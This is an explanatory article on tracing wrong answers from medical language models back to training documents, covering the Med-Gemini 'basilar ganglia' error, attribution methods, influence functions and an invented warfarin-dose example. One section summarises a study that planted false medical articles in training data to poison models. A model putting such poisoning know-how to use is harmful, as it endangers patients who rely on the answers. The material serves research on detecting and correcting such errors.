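# Debugging medical language models by tracing wrong answers to their training sources

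## What it means to trace a wrong medical answer to training sources

Developers can debug a medical language model by tracing a wrong answer to its training sources, which means searching the training data for the documents that contributed to the error. Clinicians assess those documents, then the developers correct the data and test the model again. The central technique is training data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a given output. Researchers have studied many of these steps separately, but it appears that no one has published a study of the whole process on a medical model in actual use.

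A well-known error from 2024 illustrates the problem. That May, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models built on its general-purpose model Gemini. One version, Med-Gemini-3D, writes radiology reports from CT scans. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), the research paper on the family's imaging abilities, reproduced the model's report on a head scan, which listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has no basilar ganglia. The model had combined the names of the basal ganglia, which help with motor control, learning and emotional processing, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem.

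According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Bryan Moore, a neurologist with expertise in AI, noticed the error. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals had reviewed it before publication. Moore flagged the error on LinkedIn and wrote to the paper's authors. Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its announcement without notice, and employees told Moore it was a typo. After Moore objected publicly, the company restored the original output and added a caption. The paper still contained the phrase when The Verge published its report on 4 August 2025, about fifteen months after the preprint, based on the dates in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*.

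In a caption in the current version of their announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) describe "basilar" as a "common mis-transcription" of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and add that the meaning of the report is unchanged. They also present the infarct as a real finding that the radiologist had missed.

That is a claim about training sources that someone with access to the data could check. If it is true, the training set should contain reports with the phrase "basilar ganglia", and enough of them to affect the model's output. Google does not appear to have shown any. The caption gives no example or count, and The Verge mentions none in its account of the company's replies. Outsiders cannot check because the head CT reports came from a private dataset with 657,719 training examples.

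Some circumstantial evidence supports Google's explanation. The model's output and the radiologist's report on that scan share whole sentences, including "no bleed, mass effect, midline shift or abnormal intracranial fluid is seen". The model most likely learned such stock phrases from similar reports, and it could have learned a common error the same way. But a model can also combine two familiar words that never appeared side by side in its training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination, meaning fluent but made-up output, was a more likely explanation than a typo. The cause affects what a developer can do, because correcting the training reports is an option only if some of them contain the wrong phrase.

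### How a model learns from documents

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Training consists of guessing the next token, over and over. Suppose a training report contains the phrase "old infarct in the left basal ganglia", and suppose for simplicity that "basal" is a single token. When the model reaches "left", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss measures how badly it did on the one that actually follows:

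loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.05 for "basal" gives a loss of about 3.0, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The training program then computes the gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output). Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step the other way:

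new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Next time, "basal" is a little more probable in that position. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a report containing "basilar ganglia" would make "basilar" more probable through the same calculation.

The program repeats this across a very large number of passages, usually averaging the gradients of many passages before each step. The finished parameters contain no record of which documents changed them or by how much. A model may be able to reproduce a passage that appeared many times in training, but it has no index of its sources, so tracing an answer requires estimation.

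Developers usually train medical models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a very large general corpus. Some developers follow it with continued pretraining, in which the model does the same next-token prediction on medical text such as journal articles and guidelines. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, selected dataset, often questions paired with the answers the developers want. This dataset can still be large. The Med-Gemini imaging models were fine-tuned on more than 7 million samples from 3.7 million medical images and cases.

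The training stage that an error comes from determines which documents developers have to search. In one exchange in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, the model was shown a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina and asked about treatment. It answered "Laser photocoagulation". A clinician who reviewed the exchange noted that treatment should also include injections of an anti-VEGF drug into the eye. The fine-tuning set contained no question-and-answer pairs about treatment, and the paper attributes such answers to medical knowledge from Gemini's pretraining. The best place to start looking for the source of the omission would therefore be the pretraining corpus, which is far larger and less organized than a set of labelled retinal images.

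### Answers from memory and answers from retrieved documents

The model described so far answers from its parameters alone. Many medical systems also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when someone asks a question and give them to the model along with the question. The fetched text becomes part of the input the model continues from, and the parameters don't change.

A wrong answer can come from a source that was never in the training data. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital system Providence, described such a case to The Verge. Someone had recorded a pathology result as negative when it was positive for cancer, and an AI tool that read the patient notes kept repeating the mistake. Searching the tool's training corpus would not have found that note, and fixing the problem would have required correcting the record rather than retraining the tool.

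Corrado and Barral describe Med-Gemini models that search the web when they are uncertain, so one answer may rest on what the model learned in training and the next on a page it retrieved. Developers who want to trace errors therefore need to log what the system retrieved for each question. Even a complete log does not always identify the source of an error, because a model can retrieve the right page and still give a figure it learned in training.

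### Two meanings of "attribution"

Researchers use "attribution" both for finding the training documents that helped cause an answer, which a developer may want to know, and for finding documents that contain the same claim, which a reader wants when checking the answer. Mixing up the two causes much confusion. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution, and place both in a common framework.

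Contributive evidence is evidence that a training document helped cause a model's output. The counterfactual question is whether the output would have been different if the developers had trained the same model without that document. The answer applies only to that model and its training data, so the same document may have had no effect on another model's answer.

Corroborative evidence shows that a document states or implies what the output says, whether or not the model was trained on that document. If two unrelated models produced the same sentence, the same documents would corroborate it for both. In ordinary English, corroborating a claim makes it more believable, but here the term only means that the document and the output agree, so a forum post with a false dose corroborates an answer that gives the same false dose.

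Neither kind of evidence implies the other. A web page published after training ended may match the answer word for word, but it cannot have caused the answer. Methods that estimate contribution sometimes pick out documents with no evident connection to the subject. Worledge and colleagues argue that debugging needs both kinds of evidence, because removing an influential but unrelated document may well leave the answer's meaning unchanged.

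A training report containing Med-Gemini's phrase "basilar ganglia" would be corroborative evidence. To show that such reports led the model to write the phrase, Google would also need contributive evidence, such as a model retrained without those reports that no longer makes the mistake. Google makes the contributive claim in its caption but does not seem to have published either kind of evidence.

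### The procedure in outline

To trace a wrong answer, developers first record the exact question, the answer and anything the system retrieved. They then consider whether the training data are a likely cause. Often they may not be. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, and such errors may have no faulty document behind them. If the data do look suspect, the developers estimate how much each training document influenced the answer, for example with influence functions, a calculus-based approximation that avoids retraining the model. They also search the corpus for text that matches the wrong claim. If the answer cited sources, they check whether those sources support it and follow the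 references back to where the claim began. Clinicians then review the documents flagged by these steps. The developers correct or remove the faulty ones, retrain the model, and test it on the original question and on questions it used to get right.

Worledge and colleagues briefly proposed the core of this approach for medical question answering. They suggested combining contributive and corroborative evidence to flag sources, which developers and medical experts would then inspect. They named Med-PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, as a candidate but ran no experiment on it. They also thought fine-tuning data might be the most practical place to start, since developers can afford to repeat fine-tuning but not to retrain a large model from scratch.

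### An invented example: the wrong warfarin dose

The following example illustrates the steps. Its model and training documents are invented, but the facts about the drugs are real.

Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders blood clotting. A user asks a medical model for the usual daily maintenance dose, and the model answers 20 mg. The usual range is about 2 to 10 mg, and doctors adjust the dose for each patient using the INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots. According to RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), a US drug label, the target for most patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke) is an INR between 2.0 and 3.0. An INR above 4.0 gives most patients no added benefit and raises the risk of bleeding, which can be fatal. A patient who followed the model's answer and took 20 mg a day could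 be seriously harmed.

The model answered from memory, with no retrieval. Five of its training documents are candidates:

| Document | Training stage | Content | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining | Forum post giving 20 mg as the usual daily dose of warfarin | No |
| B | Pretraining | Drug label for warfarin | Yes |
| C | Pretraining | Text giving 20 mg as a daily dose of rivaroxaban, another anticoagulant | Yes |
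| D | Fine-tuning | Question about warfarin dosing whose answer key is 20 mg | No |
| E | Pretraining | Copy of A on another website | No |

Documents A and E both support the wrong answer. Because they are identical, removing A alone may change nothing, since the model would still learn the same figure from E. Document B contradicts the answer, but a method that measures influence could still flag it because it may have helped the model learn how sentences about warfarin dosing are usually worded.

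Document C is a harder case because its figure is right. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for rivaroxaban gives 20 mg once daily for adults with atrial fibrillation not caused by a heart-valve problem, provided their kidneys work well enough. Doctors also prescribe warfarin for atrial fibrillation, so texts about the two drugs share much of their vocabulary, and the number could have slipped from one drug to the other, much as "basilar" may have slipped into "basal ganglia". If that happened, C contributed to the error without corroborating it. If C were deleted, the model would lose a correct fact about rivaroxaban.

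Document D contains a plain mistake and is the easiest of the five to test. The developers can correct the answer key, repeat the fine-tuning and ask the model about warfarin again.

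## Which wrong medical answers come from the training data

A medical model can give a wrong answer for at least five reasons. It may have learned from a false document, or from a true one that is out of date or describes a different case. The fact may have been so rare in training that the model guessed. The question or the text that the system retrieved may have contained a mistake. Or the model may have had the right facts and reasoned badly from them. Developers need a rough idea of the cause before they search the corpus, because the search returns something different in each case. The table applies the five causes to the invented warfarin error.

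| Cause | How a model could arrive at 20 mg | What tracing can return |
|---|---|---|
| False document | A forum post or an answer key gives 20 mg for warfarin | The post or answer key, and any copies |
| True document, outdated or misapplied | A text gives 20 mg for rivaroxaban | A correct document that someone has to read in context |
| Rare or missing fact | The corpus has little on warfarin doses, so the model guesses from similar drugs | Accurate documents about other drugs, or nothing relevant |
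| Error in the supplied text | A patient's note lists 20 mg by mistake | The note, if the developers logged it |
| Faulty reasoning | The model knows the patient takes 10 mg a day and adds up two days | Often nothing that a change to the data would fix |

### Sorting errors by what the corpus contains

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) classifies hallucinations by their relation to the training data. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the pretraining data but the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained an incorrect fact, or a true one that loses its meaning out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, and the model overgeneralized. In tasks such as summarizing, where the model works from a text in the prompt, a fourth source of hallucinations is inferences that the text doesn't support.

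False and misapplied documents both fall under Type B, and most gaps fall under Type C. Reasoning errors will often look like Type A. The scheme has no category for a mistake that the model repeats from the prompt, because the supplied text supports what the model wrote.

Types A and B can overlap. The corpus in the warfarin example contains both a correct drug label and a forum post with the wrong dose, so the 20 mg answer belongs to both types. Type A is a weak clue in medicine because a corpus taken from the web almost certainly contains the right dose for any common drug.

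HALoGEN tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks and traced samples of their errors to pretraining corpora. The results varied widely by task. When models wrote code that relied on nonexistent software packages, the package names often appeared in the corpora: 28 of 73 for Olmo, a model with public training data, and 21 of 29 for Meta's Llama-3-70B. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the data. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. In summaries by the more capable models, 83% of the errors came from mishandling the supplied text.

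None of the nine tasks consisted of clinical questions, so these shares don't carry over to medicine. Meta and OpenAI had not published their training data, so the team searched public corpora instead. Even a match in a model's actual training data is only corroborative evidence, and Ravichander and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

### False documents

The clearest evidence that false documents cause wrong medical answers comes from an experiment in which researchers planted them in training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used The Pile, a public dataset on which many developers have trained models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appear more than 14 million times in The Pile. They then replaced a small part of the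 training text with articles that read like medical research but contradicted accepted practice.

The team trained its models from scratch, with and without the false articles. The paper's supplement describes one clean model and six corrupted ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles supplied 0.5% or 1% of the corrupted models' training tokens. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and lowered the share from false articles to as little as 0.001%. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from the clean and corrupted models and judged whether each could harm a patient.

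In the test with the lowest share of misinformation, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content still rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper that Victor Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at that level contained incorrect information, and that corrupted models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the team had not targeted.

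The rise in harmful text is contributive evidence because the clean and corrupted models differed in whether they had seen the false articles. This evidence applies to the planted articles as a group and doesn't link any one harmful passage to any one article. The spread of harmful text to other subjects makes errors harder to trace, because a false statement about one treatment might come partly from false documents about another. A search for text that matches the wrong answer would miss those documents.

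The corrupted models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which include exam questions and questions about research abstracts. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to look for a problem. One likely reason for the similar scores is that the benchmarks cover medicine broadly, while the planted articles covered a limited set of topics.

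Three attempts to repair the models after training also failed to reduce harmful text significantly: telling a model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning one on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The models were small and lacked the instruction-following training that commercial systems receive. Results may differ for systems with that training, according to the supplement.

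A corpus can contain false medical claims that nobody planted deliberately. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from unmoderated web sources. Those sources are a sensible place to start looking for the origin of a wrong answer. Alber's team counted the general web crawl and video subtitles among these sources, and treated PubMed as well protected.

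Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as triplets (a first concept, a relation and a second concept). GPT-4 extracts triplets from the model's text, and the program looks for the closest match in a graph of 416,302 triplets compiled from PubMed. If the graph doesn't contain the claim, the program flags the passage as potentially harmful. The program has to reverse this result for negative statements. Otherwise it would reject the true sentence "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (bleeding in the brain), because the graph has no entry that says aspirin treats it.

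On whole passages, the check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%, meaning it caught about 92 of every 100 harmful passages and about 20 of every 100 passages it flagged were harmless. It also flags correct statements that are missing from the graph, which could be a problem with new treatments. Developers can use the check to identify answers that need tracing, but it doesn't examine the training data.

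### True documents that are old or misapplied

HALoGEN examined some of the training documents that matched software packages the models had invented, and found few plain falsehoods. Some documents named packages that had since become obsolete. Others named private files within a single project, or parts of a larger package. The models had taken names that were correct in those documents and used them out of context.

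Many medical documents are out of date. TechSpot notes that PubMed contains papers on treatments and tests that have since been replaced by better-supported ones. An old trial report may accurately record what its researchers did and still be a bad basis for treating someone now.

Differences in local conventions also cause errors. Artsi and colleagues point out that US laboratories report HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a percentage, while British and European laboratories use mmol/mol. A result of 7% equals 53 mmol/mol, and a model that mixes up the scales can get a treatment threshold badly wrong. Artsi and colleagues also mention that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America, so an instruction to use eye drops "OD" could be correct in both places but mean different things.

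Tracing can find such documents, but a reviewer who checks only whether they are true will approve them. The reviewer also has to know the date, the country and the kind of patient the text describes, and the training corpus may not have kept that information. Deleting the document may also remove something the model should know, as with the rivaroxaban text in the warfarin example.

### Gaps that the model fills

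A model can produce a confident answer about a drug that its training data barely covers, because drug names contain clues. Naming bodies give related drugs a common affix, usually an ending, so a name ending in "-cillin" suggests a penicillin antibiotic. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far models rely on these affixes. The researchers worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 publishes the training corpus, they could count how often each drug appeared in it.

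Researchers began by testing ten language models on invented drug names. Some names, such as "dimicillin", combined a meaningless stem with a real drug ending, while others, such as "dimiglimto", were entirely meaningless. Overall, the models were more likely to accept a drug as real if its name had a real ending, and the effect was strong in two models with extra medical training. Even "tablecillin" could be mistaken for a real medicine. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug with a real ending, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of its answers.

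The researchers then applied the idea to 653 real drugs. They compared each drug's name with three altered forms, making ten sets of invented replacements per drug. Each form has a two-letter label, in which the first letter describes the stem and the second the affix, with R for real and N for invented ("nonce"). For ampicillin, RR is the name itself, NR could be "dimicillin", RN keeps "ampi" and changes the ending, and NN could be "dimiglimto".

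For each form they recorded a probability, p. In the multiple-choice task, p was the probability the model gave to the correct definition of the drug among four options. In the open task, the model answered whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition, and p was the probability of "Yes", which the researchers took as a sign that the model treated the drug as real. They computed three scores:

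affix score = (p(NR) − p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

stem score = (p(RN) − p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

holistic score = (p(RR) − p(NR) − p(RN) + p(NN)) / (p(RR) − p(NN))

The denominator is the total effect of using the drug's real name instead of a meaningless one. The affix score is the share of that effect that the real ending produces alone, and the stem score is the share that the real stem produces alone. The holistic score is the remaining share, which appears only when the real stem and ending occur together. Of the three scores, it comes closest to measuring knowledge of the particular drug.

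Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for the real name, 0.70 with only the real ending, 0.20 with only the real stem and 0.10 with neither. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75, so the model gets most of its answer from the ending. The other two scores are 0.125 each, and the three scores always add up to 1.

Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over the ten sets and assigned each drug to the category with the highest score, provided it led by at least 0.1. Otherwise they called the drug mixed. If the total effect was not reliably above 0.1, they recorded no signal. Olmo 3's results were:

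| Category | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 384 (59%) | 334 (51%) |
| Affix | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| Holistic | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| Stem | 11 (2%) | 34 (5%) |
| Mixed | 23 (4%) | 33 (5%) |

For more than half of the drugs, the model's response to the real name was hard to distinguish from its response to a meaningless one. In the multiple-choice task, the model did almost as well on affix-driven drugs as on holistic ones, choosing the right definition for 74% and 76% of them respectively. The ending of a drug's name is a good guide to its class but a worse guide to what that particular drug treats. The gap was wider in the open task, where the model recognized 59% of affix-driven drugs as real medicines, against 70% of holistic ones.

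Most of the unrecognized drugs did appear in the corpus. Only 37 of the 653 names never appeared, and 122 appeared fewer than 100 times, so at least 262 of the 384 drugs with no signal in the multiple-choice task appeared 100 times or more. Some of these may have shown no signal because the model's responses varied a lot between the ten sets, but a drug can clearly be present in the corpus without the model having learned much about it.

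Among the drugs that did give a signal, the link with frequency was weak. The holistic score rose with the number of times a name appeared, with correlations of 0.17 in the multiple-choice task and 0.19 in the open one. The affix score fell with frequency in the multiple-choice task (−0.21) but had no significant relation to it in the open task, where the stem score fell instead (−0.22). The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how readily the model recognized each drug. These correlations fit the idea that models fall back on a drug's ending when they have seen little about the drug, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. They don't establish where the shortcut comes from, although Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), which describes the corpus search with the phrase-lookup tool infini-gram, says the team showed this.

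The shortcut can make an answer wrong, as it did for antazoline, an antihistamine. The researchers asked Olmo 3 whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, which is eye inflammation caused by allergies. The model described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which might reduce redness but would not treat the allergy, and recommended antihistamines instead. The description fits naphazoline, a decongestant whose name has the same ending.

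Antazoline had an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52. The affix score means that "-azoline" on an invented stem pushed the model toward its answer more than twice as strongly as the real name did. Some eye drops combine antazoline with naphazoline, so texts that mention both could also have added to the confusion.

Mo and colleagues don't appear to have traced this answer to particular documents. A search might well return accurate pages about naphazoline, and deleting them would only create another gap. The model needs more text about antazoline. Such borrowing seems to be common. In Mo and colleagues' review of 70 answers that treated invented drugs as real, 79% contained information that belonged to real drugs, often alongside made-up details.

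Frequency was also a poor guide to answer quality for medical terms in general. In *TrackList*, Buhnila, Sinha and Constant (2025) asked small, open models for definitions, examples and other kinds of explanation of 6,170 medical terms. They scored each answer by how close its meaning was to a reference answer, then compared the scores with the number of training documents that contained the term. For an early Olmo model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.27 for definitions and 0.05 for examples. For a Pythia model of the same size, the correlation for definitions was slightly negative.

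Some answers do seem to reflect gaps in the training data. Asked for examples of cardiovascular disease, a model offered a heart attack. Asked for examples of severe motor disorders, a much rarer phrase, it replied that the answer was severe motor disorders. But the paper's conclusion that models tend to be less accurate on frequent terms than on rare ones conflicts with the positive correlations it reports between frequency and accuracy. The measurements are also rough. The most frequent terms include "control" and "function", which appear in computer code, and the scoring method gives credit to answers that merely repeat the term.

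A developer who searches the training data for a fact and finds no mention of it, even under other spellings and synonyms, has probably found a gap in the data. Finding many mentions is only weak evidence that the model learned the fact.

### Errors in the question or the retrieved text

Sometimes the false statement is in the prompt. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested this on nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The researchers used hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. They worded each case in several ways, some neutral and some emotional or leading.

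One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk for their symptoms. Several models accepted the advice as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said the models can treat confident medical language as true by default.

The source of the fabricated discharge advice is the note itself. Training may still have contributed, since a model trained on many reliable discharge notes could have learned to treat text in that format as reliable, but no single training document would have caused that. The Reddit myths are harder to classify because they were circulating online before the study. A model that repeated one could have taken it from the prompt, its training data, or both.

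In other cases the supplied text is right and the model misreports it. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits. Only 33% were free of errors, and 42% contained hallucinations. Mistakes in the study included examination findings reported as positive when they were negative in the record, and symptoms made up to fill blanked-out parts of the record. Developers can find these errors by comparing the summary with the record, without looking at the training data.

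### Faulty reasoning

Results on real patient cases point to faulty reasoning, as did the physicians' judgments in the study by Kim and colleagues. In a study that Artsi and colleagues summarize, researchers gave models more than 2,400 hospital cases involving common abdominal complaints. Physicians made the right diagnosis in 88–93% of cases, and the best model scored 16–25 percentage points lower. The models had trouble especially when the relevant information arrived over time, and small changes in its order could change their answers. They were versions of Llama 2, which is now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

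If a model's diagnosis changes when two laboratory results are given in a different order, a missing or false fact is an unlikely cause. Tracing methods will still rank the training documents, because they can score any answer against any document. The top documents may be accurate texts about the same disease, or worked cases with a similar style of argument. If many of the worked cases contain the same faulty reasoning, developers could learn something from them. Otherwise, developers probably need to change how they train the model to reason.

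### Quick tests that separate the causes

A few inexpensive tests can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer before anyone searches a large corpus. The studies above used some of these tests for research, but nobody seems to have measured how reliably they identify the causes of errors in a working medical product.

Developers can start by asking the question again without the retrieved documents or the patient's notes. If the error disappears, the supplied text is the most likely cause. If it remains, the model can produce it from memory. Developers can also put the correct fact in the prompt. If the model answers correctly when given the drug label, for example, it probably lacked the fact or had learned a wrong one. If it is still wrong, it may be misreading the label or reasoning badly. This second test suits models that follow instructions. Alber's small models kept producing harmful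 text with PubMed abstracts in the prompt, even though they had learned the false claims in training.

Developers can look for reasoning errors by asking the model for each fact separately. If it states the usual warfarin range and interprets the patient's INR correctly, but then recommends 20 mg, the error is in how it combined those facts. Developers can also test for reasoning errors by changing the order of the facts in the case.

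Paraphrasing the question, or asking it many times, shows how stable the wrong answer is. Artsi and colleagues describe a measure called semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × log of that share)

If a model answers 20 mg ten times out of ten, the entropy of its answers is 0. If it answers 20 mg five times, 5 mg three times and 10 mg twice, the entropy is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing. A stable wrong answer is more likely to have a specific cause, such as a false document that the model saw many times in training.

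Repeating the same wrong answer doesn't prove that such a document exists, because a misleading drug name could also cause the same mistake every time. For drug questions, developers can keep the name's ending and invent the rest, as Mo and colleagues did. If the model gives the same answer for "dimicillin" as for the real drug, it is probably relying on the ending. Asking the model to explain its answer is much less useful. In a sample of 70 drugs for which the affix drove the model's answers, Olmo 3 chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the affix in only three of its explanations.

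Finally, developers can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. Mo's team followed 50 affix-driven and 50 holistic drugs through Olmo 3's checkpoints and measured how strongly the model associated each name with the right drug class. The affix-driven associations formed earlier, and those for invented names with the same endings strengthened along with those for real names. Knowledge tied to a particular drug came later. A developer tracing a false dose could similarly look for when the model became more likely to give it, and start by checking the documents the model saw shortly before.

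An even simpler method is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Meditron3-7B is the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B with added medical training. In the open task, Qwen treated 36% of the invented drugs with real endings as real medicines, while Meditron treated 71% as real. Since the two models share the same pretraining, the increase likely comes from the medical training. That training material may still contain no false documents, because if every drug name in it was real, the model could have learned to expect all drug names to be real.

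## Scoring training documents by their influence on a wrong answer

If the quick tests point to the training data, developers need a way to choose which documents to read first. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without one document, ask the question again, and repeat this for every document in the corpus, but that takes too much computation for a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, gives a figure of about 5,700 GPU-hours for checking its attributions by retraining.

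Influence functions estimate the result of that retraining from the finished model's gradients. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

### Choosing what to measure

An influence score estimates how much a training document changed a number computed from the model, and developers have to choose that number. The simplest choice is log p(wrong), the log-probability of the wrong answer, which is the negative of the loss on that answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to search the pretraining data of models built by the AI company Anthropic.

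A drawback of this measure for debugging is that a document can get a positive score without making the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. Suppose the model gives "20 mg" a probability of 0.4 and "5 mg" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to replies such as "ask your doctor". A document that teaches the model to answer dosing questions with a number might raise the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.25. Log p(wrong) then goes up by 0.22, so the document gets a positive score even though it raises both probabilities by the same proportion.

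The margin between the two answers avoids this problem:

f = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

In the example, f is log 2 (about 0.69) both before and after the change, so the document's influence score for the error is zero.

The margin also removes most of the effect of wording. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the two answers are "The usual daily dose is 20 mg" and "The usual daily dose is 5 mg", the terms for "The usual daily dose is" are identical, so they cancel in both the margin and the gradient of f. The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice between 20 and 5.

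This works only if the error is the only difference between the two answers. "Between 2 and 10 mg, adjusted to the INR" is a better answer for a patient, but its different wording would make the score reflect style again. Since several warfarin doses are correct, developers could also repeat the calculation with 3 mg and 7 mg and see which documents rank high each time.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, use a similar contrast, building on a 2022 method by Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto. They score each training example against a set of outputs with a hallucination and a set without one, then take the difference. They also subtract the example's score on the model before fine-tuning, so that knowledge the model already had doesn't count. In their tests on summaries with swapped place names, such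 as "China" for "England", subtracting the score from before fine-tuning improved the results more than any other step they examined.

### Deriving the score

Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over N documents as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(document, θ)

Call the best parameters θ\*. At that point the gradient of J is zero, because otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further. Now give one document a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes

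J(θ) + ε L(document, θ)

The best parameters shift by a small amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

∇J(θ\* + Δ) + ε∇L(document, θ\* + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇J(θ\* + Δ) is approximately ∇J(θ\*) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Since ∇J(θ\*) is zero, only HΔ remains. In the other term, θ\* can stand in for θ\* + Δ, because the difference is ε times Δ, a product of two small numbers. This leaves

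HΔ + ε∇L(document) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(document)

The margin changes by about ∇f·Δ, the dot product of its gradient with the shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

score = −∇f·H⁻¹∇L(document)

A positive score means that giving the document more weight favors the wrong answer. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N corresponds to removing the document. The estimated change in f is the score multiplied by ε.

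The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives its curvature. In a valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor, the same push moves a ball much farther along the floor than up the sides. Similarly, the loss curves sharply in directions where many training documents depend on the current parameter values, so one more document can't move the parameters far. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the document's effect in those directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

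### Scores for the warfarin documents

Suppose that the warfarin model has only two parameters, with ∇f = (2, 1). Raising either parameter favors 20 mg over the right dose, and raising the first has twice the effect. Suppose that H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the loss has four times as much curvature in the first parameter as in the second. For simplicity, the calculation treats all five documents as part of one training set, although D comes from fine-tuning.

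∇f and H are the same for every document, so ∇f·H⁻¹ needs to be calculated only once. It is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). The score for D, the answer key with the wrong dose, is −(0.5 × 0 + 1 × −3) = 3.0. The score for C, the correct text about rivaroxaban, is −(0.5 × −4 + 1 × 0.5) = 1.5.

| Document | ∇L | Score | Score without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong answer key | (0, −3) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A: forum post with wrong dose | (−2, −1) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
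| E: copy of A | (−2, −1) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| C: correct rivaroxaban text | (−4, 0.5) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| B: warfarin drug label | (1, 1) | −1.5 | −3.0 |

Leaving H out reverses the order of the four documents with positive scores. C moves from fourth to first because its large gradient lies mainly in the direction where the rest of the training data strongly constrain the parameters. A developer who skipped H would start with C, an accurate document about another drug, and read the faulty answer key last.

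A document can rank first and still have too little influence to explain the error. If the full training set had 1,000 documents, removing D would lower f by about 3.0/1,000, or 0.003, and removing A, C, D and E together would lower it by 0.0085. If the model preferred the wrong answer by a margin of 0.69, the calculation predicts that it would still give that answer after either removal.

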